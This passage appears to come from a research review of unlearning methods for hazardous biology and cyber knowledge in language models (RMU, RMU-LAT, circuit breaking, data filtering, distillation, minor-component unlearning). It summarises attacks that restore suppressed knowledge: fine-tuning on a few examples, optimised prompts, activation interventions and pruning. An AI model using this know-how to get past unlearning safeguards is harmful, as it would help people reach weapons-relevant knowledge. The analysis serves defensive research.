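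"Not consistently better" is a milder result than Che and colleagues' 7-point deficit, since RMU-LAT may still have done better in some comparisons. The second study also graded the models in a second way, which makes the finding a little more general. Besides checking which option letter a model ranked highest, the researchers had it write out its answer, and another model judged whether that answer implied the correct option. Two worked examples in the prompt showed the expected format. The answers still had to come from the four options, so this tests whether the model can produce an answer, but not whether it could explain a hazardous subject unprompted.

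Quantization did little to undo the unlearning in any method based on moving activations. Storing the weights in four bits lowered these models' WMDP-Bio accuracy slightly and their general ability by more. For plain RMU, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 27% to 26% and MMLU from 60% to 56%. The small drop on WMDP-Bio isn't evidence of better unlearning, because the compressed model became worse in general.

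### Is the protection only local?

Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU-LAT provides only "local robustness", meaning it resists small disturbances close to those used in training but fails beyond them. They compare it to adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence that trained image classifiers to give similar scores to a picture and a version altered to fool them. Other researchers later argued that logit pairing protected classifiers much less than standard adversarial training did.

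As further support, they plotted how the loss on forget text changes as the model's weights move away from their trained values. The resulting surface was smooth for TAR and irregular for RMU-LAT. A smooth surface suggests that small weight changes won't suddenly restore the knowledge, while an irregular one may have a steep slope nearby that fine-tuning can follow to recover it.

The explanation is reasonable, but the plot is weak evidence for it. Without a plot for plain RMU, it's impossible to tell whether the latent attacker made the surface rougher, slightly smoother or neither. TAR is also a poor comparison. In Che and colleagues' tests it left the model hardly able to hold a conversation, and Fan and colleagues found a marked drop in its ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems. A model with that much damage might have a smooth surface because its output is mostly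 incoherent at all nearby points.

Another, simpler explanation is that RMU-LAT trains the model to withstand changes to its activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. One of the two protected versions of NPO uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) had applied to unlearning. At each step, SAM looks for a small change to the weights that would undo the most unlearning, then trains the model to withstand it. TAR simulates an attacker who fine-tunes, so both methods train against something close to the real attack. RMU-LAT's simulated attacker can only change activations within a set bound, but fine-tuning can move them any distance and can simply reverse the changes that RMU made to layers 5 to 7.

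That doesn't explain the jailbreak result, because a prompt changes the activations, not the weights. If anything, RMU-LAT should have done better against jailbreaks. Łucki's version of GCG may shift activations by more than the bound used in RMU-LAT's training, or act on tokens before the hazardous text begins, which that training would not have covered. Nobody has measured how far a successful prompt moves the activations of an RMU-LAT model.

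The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Members of the same research group had developed both protected versions of NPO, and the team searched for good settings for them but used Che and colleagues' published settings for RMU-LAT. Any weakness in those settings would affect both retests, so the two unfavourable results are weaker evidence than they would be if each team had tuned RMU-LAT itself.

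Neither team tested the Zephyr model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and more recent work has tended to leave out RMU-LAT. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs a varied set of jailbreaks on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B and reports the highest accuracy any of them achieves, but the five methods it tests include plain RMU and not RMU-LAT. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* adds other protections to RMU, including SAM, and doesn't test a latent attacker.

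### Why do the results conflict?

The table compares the original biology results with the first retest. "After attack" is the result at the best of three stopping points for the Zephyr models and under the best tampering attack for the Llama models.

| | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Zephyr-7B, RMU-LAT | Llama-3-8B, RMU | Llama-3-8B, RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 31.9% | 25.0% | 26% | 32% |
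| After attack | 50.3% | 43.0% | 57% | 64% |
| Points regained | 18.4 | 18.0 | 31 | 32 |
| Share of gap recovered | 60% | 48% | 70% | 84% |

The two studies disagree on whether RMU or RMU-LAT regained the larger share, but in each study the attack raised both models' scores by almost the same number of points. Whichever model started lower therefore also finished lower, by a similar margin. The studies conflict mostly on the scores before any attack, which leaves the question of why the latent attacker deepened RMU's unlearning on Zephyr but made it shallower on Llama.

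The models already differed before anyone attacked them, so stronger attacks can't be the reason. The extra passages and steps probably explain why recovery was greater overall on Llama (31 or 32 points, compared with 18 on Zephyr), although the change of model may have contributed. Llama also had a higher score to begin with, 70% compared with Zephyr's 62.5%.

Chance is a more plausible explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained three models per method and Che and colleagues apparently one, so a single unlucky run could have put RMU-LAT behind. If runs on Llama vary as much as those on Zephyr did, the studies' results before attack (6.9 points in RMU-LAT's favour and 6 in RMU's) are about 2.3 standard errors apart, which chance alone would seldom produce. On the same assumption, the results after attack are less than one standard error apart, because scores on Zephyr varied so much, so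 the final accuracies don't really conflict. These figures are rough because three runs give only a crude estimate of the variation.

The training settings seem to be the most likely cause. Che and colleagues list the same values for RMU and RMU-LAT: a target length c of 20, a weight α of 90 on the retain loss, and the same layers, learning rate and batch size. They list no perturbation bound, attack layer or number of attack steps for RMU-LAT. They say they tuned the listed settings, and RMU's score of 26% suggests they suited RMU. But RMU-LAT also depends on the attack's size and layer, and a bound chosen for Zephyr, where c was 6.5 and α was 1,200, could easily be wrong for a different model with a target three times as long.

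The results are consistent with an attacker that was too strong. When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked an earlier layer of Zephyr, too strong an attacker kept the model from unlearning at all, and a milder form of the same problem could have left RMU-LAT at 32%. It would also help explain why RMU-LAT scored slightly better than RMU on MMLU and MT-Bench, since a model that changes less tends to lose less of its general ability, though RMU-LAT scored lower on AGIEval. Another possibility is that RMU-LAT needed longer training, because the model has to learn to reach the random vector from many shifted starting points instead of one.

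Even plain RMU has no agreed settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) applied RMU to the same model with c = 50 and α = 5,000, chosen after trying four values of each. Its c is two and a half times as large as in the later study, its α more than 50 times as large, and its learning rate four times as high. Because the two studies used such different values for RMU alone, results from a single set of values are weak evidence about RMU-LAT, which has several more settings to tune.

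The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. The Zephyr models unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, whereas the Llama models unlearned only biology. Training on two forget sets could change how much latent adversarial training helps, but no experiment separates this effect from that of changing the model.

Better settings might have improved RMU-LAT's results on Llama without making it more resistant to fine-tuning. If it had started at 25%, as it did on Zephyr, and regained the same 32 points, it would have finished at 57%, level with RMU. To finish clearly ahead, it would have needed to regain fewer points, but in the biology results from both studies it regained at most half a point less than RMU.

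## Was the recovered knowledge still in the model, or did the attack teach it again?

WMDP accuracy can rise after fine-tuning either because the knowledge stayed in the weights and fine-tuning made it usable again, or because the knowledge was removed and the model learned it again from the attacker's text. Relearning is a serious possibility when the attacker trains on the forget set, which for biology includes the papers behind the test questions. If the knowledge was only hidden, someone with no hazardous documents can get it out of the model, whereas if it was removed, the attacker has to supply it and gains much less from the model.

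Researchers have tried to distinguish retained knowledge from relearned knowledge with attacks that supply little or no relevant information. The main studies tested plain RMU, not RMU-LAT, so they provide only indirect evidence about the combined method.

### Attacks that supply almost nothing new

Łucki and colleagues attacked the plain RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. It scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

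| Attack on plain RMU | What it changes | Data used | WMDP-Bio after attack | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 10 retain-set examples (harmless biology) | 61.6% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 94% |
| Intervention on activations | Activations only | Questions on the forget topics, and the original model for comparison | 64.7% | 101% |
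| Pruning | Weights, by deletion only | Forget-set text and MMLU questions | 54.0% | 70% |
| Optimised text before the question | Text only, though finding it takes access to the model's internals | 6 WMDP questions | 53.9% | 70% |

The ten harmless examples raised accuracy by 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers on the 1,273 questions. Each example had at most 1,024 tokens, so together they were no longer than a long magazine article. They could hardly have contained the answers to 400 specialist questions, even if they hadn't been chosen to exclude hazardous material. The five forget-set examples did come from hazardous literature, but five abstracts are far too little text to reteach the subject.

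The intervention on activations is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because it did not change the weights and so could not have taught the model anything. It was also the same for every question, so it could not have supplied individual answers. The best version relied on a comparison with the original model, which an attacker may not have, but versions without that comparison reached 52.5% and 54.6%. Pruning also suggests that the knowledge remained, since deleting weights is unlikely to add facts.

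Results on WMDP-Cyber were similar. RMU had lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 27.7%, and the intervention, pruning and five forget-set examples each raised it back to between 41% and 42%. Łucki and colleagues give these figures less weight because the gap is much smaller.

Some of the recovery may come from a repaired ability to compare the four options, rather than from hidden or new knowledge. That ability alone can take a large model to around 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it might account for much of the two results near 54%, but it doesn't explain scores above 60% well.

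### Could the attack have supplied the answers?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks of this kind can add information to the model, and that researchers have been too quick to conclude that unlearning failed.

One fine-tuning experiment used questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before these questions were written. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of them, it answered questions about other invented authors more accurately. The model could not have known those facts, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Fine-tuning on a retain set can therefore improve accuracy on a forget set even when the two have no facts in common.

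This is a fair warning, but it applies only weakly to the ten-example result. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary documents, not on multiple-choice questions, so it had no opportunity to learn how question writers disguise a right answer. They also used ten examples, where Feng and colleagues used at least 100. (Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% result as coming from five retain-set examples. Łucki and colleagues' own table attributes it to the forget set.)

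The search for the optimised prompt used only six questions, so it had no way to encode answers to the 1,267 it never saw. In principle, the prompt was long enough to contain the answers. Specifying the right option out of four takes two bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits.

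In another, more convincing experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had memorised them. They then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string of text that would help answer them. Putting this string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. A 14-point gain therefore doesn't prove that a prompt has reversed unlearning. It may not prove that the prompt taught the model anything either, since a small model may contain more knowledge than its answers in this format usually show.

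The result of a prompt attack also depends on how one asks for the answer. With the optimised text in place, accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable option letter, but only 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing does not give 25% on a written answer. Even so, the attack clearly restored the ability to choose an answer more than the ability to give one. Łucki and colleagues had also found that some of their strings made the model conversational again but often confidently wrong, while the strings that raised the test score most did not always restore conversation.

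That is a real limitation of the attack for someone who wants usable help, but it is a weaker defence of RMU, because a model that consistently picks the right letter must be getting the information from somewhere.

### Deeb and Roger's test

A cleaner test would let the attacker fine-tune on plenty of data while guaranteeing that none of it contains the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, starting by defining what it means to remove information.

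Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For example, two worlds could differ only in the founding date, with a model trained and then unlearned in each. If removal is complete, an expert with full access to the final weights can only guess which world a model came from. If the two dates were equally likely and the correct one could be determined with certainty from the weights, the mutual information would be one bit.

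The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. It is also impossible to check directly, since that would mean training models in many alternative worlds. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
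3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Give the attacker T, and fine-tune the unlearned model on it.
5. Test the model on V.

Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model V, because T contains no information about V. But unlearning suppressed both sets together, so restoring access to T may also restore access to V. If the model then answers questions from V correctly, that knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

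WMDP did not meet the first condition. Some of its questions were near-duplicates, and others tested skills that practice on similar questions would improve, such as working out what a piece of code does. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by keyword and the near-duplicates by automatic comparison. Their filter was deliberately aggressive, and most of the questions it removed were probably harmless to the test. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, a set they call WMDP-Deduped. They divided it into five parts of 157, using four as T and one as V.

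The researchers mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including plain RMU. Unlearning used statements of the facts in ordinary prose, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. They ran the test with two choices of V and kept the best result on V from six learning rates and six passes through T, which inflates the scores a little. Sampling error is up to about 5.5 points either way.

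### What the 88% figure means

Deeb and Roger summarise each result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The same test also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Łucki and colleagues attacked.

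This rate can be higher than the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovered. Suppose the original model scores 60% on V after retraining. A rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores 52.8%. If unlearning had lowered its score to 25%, the attack recovered 27.8 of the 35 lost points, or 79%. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score 25% and still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%, because the formula doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing.

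The recovery rate is the better measure in another respect. It divides the attacked model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format is included in both. The share of the gap recovered compares the attacked model with an original that was not retrained. Subtracting 25 from both accuracies in Deeb and Roger's formula would combine the advantages of the two measures, and would give 79% in this example.

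*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which uses the same kind of split to score a newer defence, later reported raw accuracies for plain RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. On cybersecurity, accuracy on V fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning and rose to 54.6% after the attack, recovering 90% of the loss. On biology, it fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and rose to 49.8%, recovering 62%. The biology run also lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5%, so some of the unrecovered accuracy may reflect general damage rather than the removal of hazardous facts.

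### How far to trust the test

Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect when knowledge was gone, using random birthdays for invented people that they taught the model before unlearning. When they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays on part of the list, its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, so one part of the list revealed almost nothing about another. After two of the unlearning methods, the recovery rate was under 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so those methods left little or nothing to recover. After RMU, the rate was still high. Because the facts and the test were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that RMU hides facts that other methods can erase, at least when the model learned them recently.

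They also built a model with knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the ones the model was meant to keep. The test brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back up to 83%.

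A low score on V is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it was hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring the facts in T would not restore those in V, and the hidden knowledge would appear to have been removed. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't be used for skills such as programming. In cybersecurity, that excludes much of what a defender would most like to remove.

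RMU pushes all hazardous text towards the same vector, so it seems unlikely to hide facts one at a time. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that standard unlearning creates a shared "inhibitor", and that fine-tuning on a few facts switches it off for all of them. They applied plain RMU to Zephyr-7B, divided the WMDP questions into three parts at random and retrained on one part at a time. Accuracy on the other parts reached 39% to 46% when they retrained on questions, and 44% to 50% when they used the underlying documents. Overlap between the parts may have contributed to these scores, because the random split did not ensure that the facts were independent.

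### Does hidden knowledge count as erased?

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies RMU as erasing knowledge, although others classify it as hiding knowledge. The paper counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It therefore counts knowledge removed by RMU as erased, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. The paper also presents a method for detecting whether a model contains an answer it isn't giving. On RMU models, the method's readout fell to the level it gives for facts the model never learned.

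The definition is reasonable, but RMU doesn't seem to meet it. Łucki and colleagues recovered 24 points using optimised text, without changing any weights. Human testers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* also got suppressed knowledge out of plain RMU models over several turns of conversation, though RMU had resisted many automated attacks. The failed readout has the same weakness as the failed probes in the original RMU paper, since the model may never compute the answer.

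Measuring changes in the weights doesn't show whether the knowledge stayed in the model either. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) estimated how strongly a model's loss on different texts depends on each of its weights, before and after unlearning. For plain RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, this dependence changed by about 7% on forget text, 6% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on Wikipedia. They caution that a large change shows that the model's structure has shifted but doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

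For a defender, the data an attacker needs may matter more than whether the knowledge is called recovered or relearned. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) objects that fine-tuning on hazardous text assumes the attacker already has such text, and uses generic web text in its own tests. Łucki and colleagues avoid this objection for plain RMU by fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, and with 1,000 such examples the model recovered fully.

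### What carries over to RMU-LAT

RMU-LAT uses the same forget loss as RMU and changes the same three layers. If plain RMU works by a shared inhibitor, RMU-LAT probably does too, and fine-tuning on a few texts could disable that inhibitor in the same way.

Training against the latent attacker might still make a difference if it removes whatever in the model produces the knowledge, as Sheshadri and colleagues hoped. The 64.7% from intervening on activations in plain RMU is the result least safe to apply to RMU-LAT, because only RMU-LAT trains against changes to activations. But an intervention might still work if it is larger than the shifts used in training or comes after layer 7.

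Two results on RMU-LAT itself suggest that at least some of the knowledge survives. In the original experiment, fine-tuning on two forget-set passages raised its biology score by 18 points, or about 180 more correct answers in a sample of 1,000 questions. Two passages can't contain that many answers. However, the final score was only 43%, low enough that much of the gain could have come from repairing the model's ability to compare answer options.

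In the other result, Che and colleagues restored more than 25 points for most of their methods, probably including RMU-LAT, with a single update on 64 passages of harmless biology. The passages held at most about 33,000 tokens, and the model saw each of them once, so reteaching is unlikely to explain gains of that size. However, harmless biology is related to hazardous biology, which is why Li and colleagues avoided it as a retain set.

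Deeb and Roger's test would address that objection because it controls what the attacker's data can reveal. No published study appears to have run it on RMU-LAT, although the test works on finished models and the RMU-LAT versions of Zephyr and Llama are public.

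## Does latent adversarial training help other unlearning methods, and do newer defences do better?

Most of the evidence suggests that RMU-LAT's weakness against fine-tuning comes from trying to remove knowledge after a model has learned it, rather than from RMU or the latent attacker specifically. Adding a latent attacker to a different unlearning method did not protect it from fine-tuning either, while models trained on little hazardous text resisted fine-tuning for far longer. Some studies published in 2026 report defences that allow much less relearning than RMU, but they did not test RMU-LAT.

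### Circuit breaking with and without LAT

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. It then applied circuit breaking to some of the models, with and without LAT, so readers can distinguish the effects of filtering from those of the latent attacker.

Che and colleagues tested circuit breaking under the name representation rerouting, which turns activations on forget text at right angles to their original direction. They trained it at six layers between 5 and 30. The LAT version attacked the same six layers, with four optimisation steps per training step, whereas RMU-LAT attacks only one layer.

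The two versions performed about equally overall, although the one with LAT tended to resist some input-space attacks better. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the unlearning in both. LAT therefore did not make unlearning durable, even with a different forget loss and more attacked layers. But the experiment used only one set of LAT settings, and results in the work on RMU-LAT depended heavily on the settings.

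Circuit breaking may not have been the best method to build on. The team chose it because they read Che and colleagues' results as showing that it resisted tampering best. In those results, circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score before any attack, but plain RMU resisted tampering better.

### What filtering added

The filter used 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The strong version dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The weak version was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a trained classifier checked each flagged document and kept those it classified as harmless.

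The next table shows the models' accuracy before any attack, in percent. The third column leaves out the 405 questions that large models could answer from the options alone. For the fourth column, the models scored each answer without seeing the other options.

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without shortcut questions | Without options shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
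| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Before any attack, filtering looked no better than unlearning. Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave slightly lower scores when the options were hidden. The differences were much clearer under attack.

| Attack | Access and data | Circuit breaking, with or without LAT | Filtered training data |
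|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Text only; 16 held-out questions with answers | More resistant | More resistant than the unfiltered model, but less than circuit breaking |
| A version of GCG | Changes text only, but the search uses the model's gradients | Less resistant on average | More resistant on average |
| Latent attack | Activations at five layers; 32 held-out questions | LAT version more resistant on multiple choice | More resistant when the options were hidden |
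| Harmless fine-tuning | Weights; Wikipedia text | Protection soon lost | Scores unchanged |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Weights; the WMDP-Bio forget set | Much less resistant | Substantial resistance throughout |

The hostile fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The team estimates that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier unlearning methods did. It expects attackers to have more trouble getting high-quality hazardous text than computing power.

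The latent attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. The team suspects the attack taught the models general tricks for picking an answer. If so, the same effect may explain some of the knowledge that other latent attacks seem to recover.

Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions from the training data. To check, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained only about two points on the WMDP-Bio questions without shortcuts, so the gap of roughly ten points remained and reflected a real difference in knowledge.

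Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to worked examples and latent attacks, and may also have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning. Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained the hazardous information, which filtering doesn't protect against. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. Filtered models answered well because they could read the answer in the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not answer well. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination of defences.

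In these experiments, filtering provided the resistance to fine-tuning, circuit breaking helped when the prompt contained hazardous text, and LAT added some resistance to certain prompts. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but every filtered model had to be trained from scratch, so filtering can't help a model that already exists. The models were also weak by current standards, and the team stopped training them once they passed 50% on WMDP-Bio.

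The team also tried teaching filtered models false biology. It had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the last phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised scores on other tests, possibly because any text about biology made the models better at guessing.

### Why copying the right outputs is not enough

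Filtering shows that a model can resist relearning when it never learned much, but not why unlearning fails to produce the same result. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested one explanation, that unlearned models behave correctly but keep the knowledge in their weights.

The researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

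A third model started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two copies gave nearly the same answers before the attack, but they had started from different weights. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

RMU-LAT trains activations rather than outputs, so it differs somewhat from the kind of unlearning this experiment ruled out. But it does start from weights that contain the knowledge, and it changes only three layers. Lee and colleagues also unlearned models with three existing methods, including plain RMU, and trained new models from random weights to copy them. In each case, the copy resisted relearning better than the model it was trained to copy. RMU's gain was less impressive in arithmetic, where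 RMU had also done more damage to the skills the model was supposed to keep.

Training a new copy is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version that only partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Training the damaged model to copy the unlearned one then repairs it. The number α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α makes relearning harder but requires more repair. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing power. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

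These results and the filtering experiments favour late removal as the main explanation. But late removal need not always fail, since the scrambled models also began with the unwanted knowledge. The important factor seems to be how much of the original weights survives.

### Other designs for the latent attacker

RMU-LAT is also an unusual way to use a latent attacker, because its attacker and defender pursue different losses. Two other designs give them a shared one. The earlier is latent adversarial unlearning, which Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, proposed about the same time as Sheshadri and colleagues' work. With f for the layers before the attack and g for those after it, its objective on the forget set is:

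maximise over the weights: average of [ minimum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the forgotten answer y, and κ is the perturbation bound. The attacker lowers this loss and the defender raises it, so training is a zero-sum game. The design is close to the gradient ascent with LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues tested.

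The team applied it to gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). They tested it on RWKU, where models must forget real people, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. They report that unlearning became more than 53.5% more effective, while performance on related knowledge fell by less than 12%. They did not test weapons knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues also tested models with adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a GCG-style search adds to the end of a question. Suffixes found on the original model worked almost as well against NPO models as suffixes found on the unlearned models themselves. Searching on the original model doesn't require useful gradients from the unlearned one, so this approach might get around RMU's flat gradients, but they did not test it against RMU. Training against latent attackers made the unlearned models more resistant to such suffixes,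 which is different from making them resist fine-tuning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, addressed a problem that also troubled RMU-LAT, which is that an attacker can destabilise training. Their objective is:

minimise over the weights: maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of (forget loss + retain loss + conflict penalty)

The forget loss is a variant of NPO that lowers the probability of forget text. The attacker shifts only the activations on that text, and the bound limits each number in the activation separately. The conflict penalty applies when the weight change that improves forgetting would also harm retained knowledge.

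Training begins without an attacker. After this warm-up, the program runs the attacker only at steps where the size of the training loss gradient is below a set threshold. A large gradient suggests that the weights are still changing quickly, and an attack at that point could make the changes erratic and damage the model. The program also suspends the attacks if training later becomes unstable.

This might have helped the Llama version of RMU-LAT if too strong an attacker was limiting its unlearning. The AGTAO results don't show whether it would, because AGTAO changes the forget loss, the bound, the timing and the treatment of conflicts all at once.

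The researchers tested AGTAO on invented authors, news articles, books and WMDP-Cyber, but not on WMDP-Bio. The scores for Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity, in percent, were:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45.0 |
| LAT baseline | 26.4 | 55.9 | 46.0 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 68.0 |

The 1.1-point difference between AGTAO and the LAT baseline on WMDP-Cyber is small enough to be chance. More interestingly, AGTAO kept the model's ordinary knowledge of computer security, which RMU badly damaged. The citation given for the LAT baseline is a 2025 paper by Abbas and colleagues, so the baseline may not be RMU-LAT. The scores also come from tests without an attack, so they don't show whether delaying the attacker makes weapons knowledge harder to restore.

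### Defences against relearning in 2026

The lowest rates of relearning among these 2026 studies come from work that uses no latent attacker. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May 2026, changes which parts of an activation the forget loss can act on. Activations on forget text vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. The paper derives an approximate formula for how much of the unlearning an attack reverses along a given direction:

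share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × n)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. When the attack has run long enough for c × σ² × n to equal 3 along a dominant component, it has reversed about 95% of the change there, but only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the average direction and the most dominant components from each activation before computing the forget loss, so the loss acts on the minor components that remain. In the most successful biology experiment, the researchers combined MCU with MLP breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP breaking turns the outputs of feed-forward blocks away from their original direction, much as circuit breaking does with activations. CIR removes widely shared directions from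 each weight update.

Following Deeb and Roger, the researchers tested the combinations by retraining each model on 80% of the questions and measuring its accuracy on the rest. All the results below are for WMDP-Bio, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. It originally scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | Before retraining | After retraining | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
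| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 23.1 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 20.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 19.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 7.3 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |

MCU accounts for only part of the fall from 23.1 points to 3.6. Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference. Most of the improvement in the MLP-breaking models came from CIR, which cut the gain from 28.9 points to 7.6, and MCU then cut it by another four points. RMU also damaged general ability far more here than it did on Zephyr, so this version of RMU may not have been well tuned.

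On cybersecurity, the best combination with MCU regained 5.7 points of accuracy, compared with 26.0 for RMU. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against small changes to the weights, did better still, lowering accuracy after retraining from 31.6% to 28.5%. On biology, SAM did worse than MCU, with accuracy of 31.4% compared with 26.4%.

A method that starts with higher accuracy can also look better when judged by the number of points regained. The researchers therefore compared versions with and without MCU that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining. After retraining, the versions with MCU still had lower accuracy, at 32.6% versus 38.9% on cybersecurity and 25.4% versus 29.6% on biology. MCU also helped against an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations.

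These results are encouraging, but the test was small. After removing similar and unsuitable questions, the researchers had 144 left in biology, so the final 20% was about 29. They scored each by the probability the model gave to the right option, which is less noisy than counting right answers, but 29 is still very few. The models also unlearned short statements of the facts in the questions, whereas the RMU-LAT experiments used research papers, from which the unlearning had to generalise.

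Deeb and Roger's test can also miss knowledge that a method hides one fact at a time. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, minor components mostly carry details specific to each text, so a method that acts on them might hide facts this way. Retraining on harmless text, or on a few hazardous papers, would be a useful further check.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, published in February, reported a much less hopeful result. Their method, K-FADE, aims to suppress forget text while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. Each update has the form:

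weight change = step size × G⁻¹ × gradient of the forget loss

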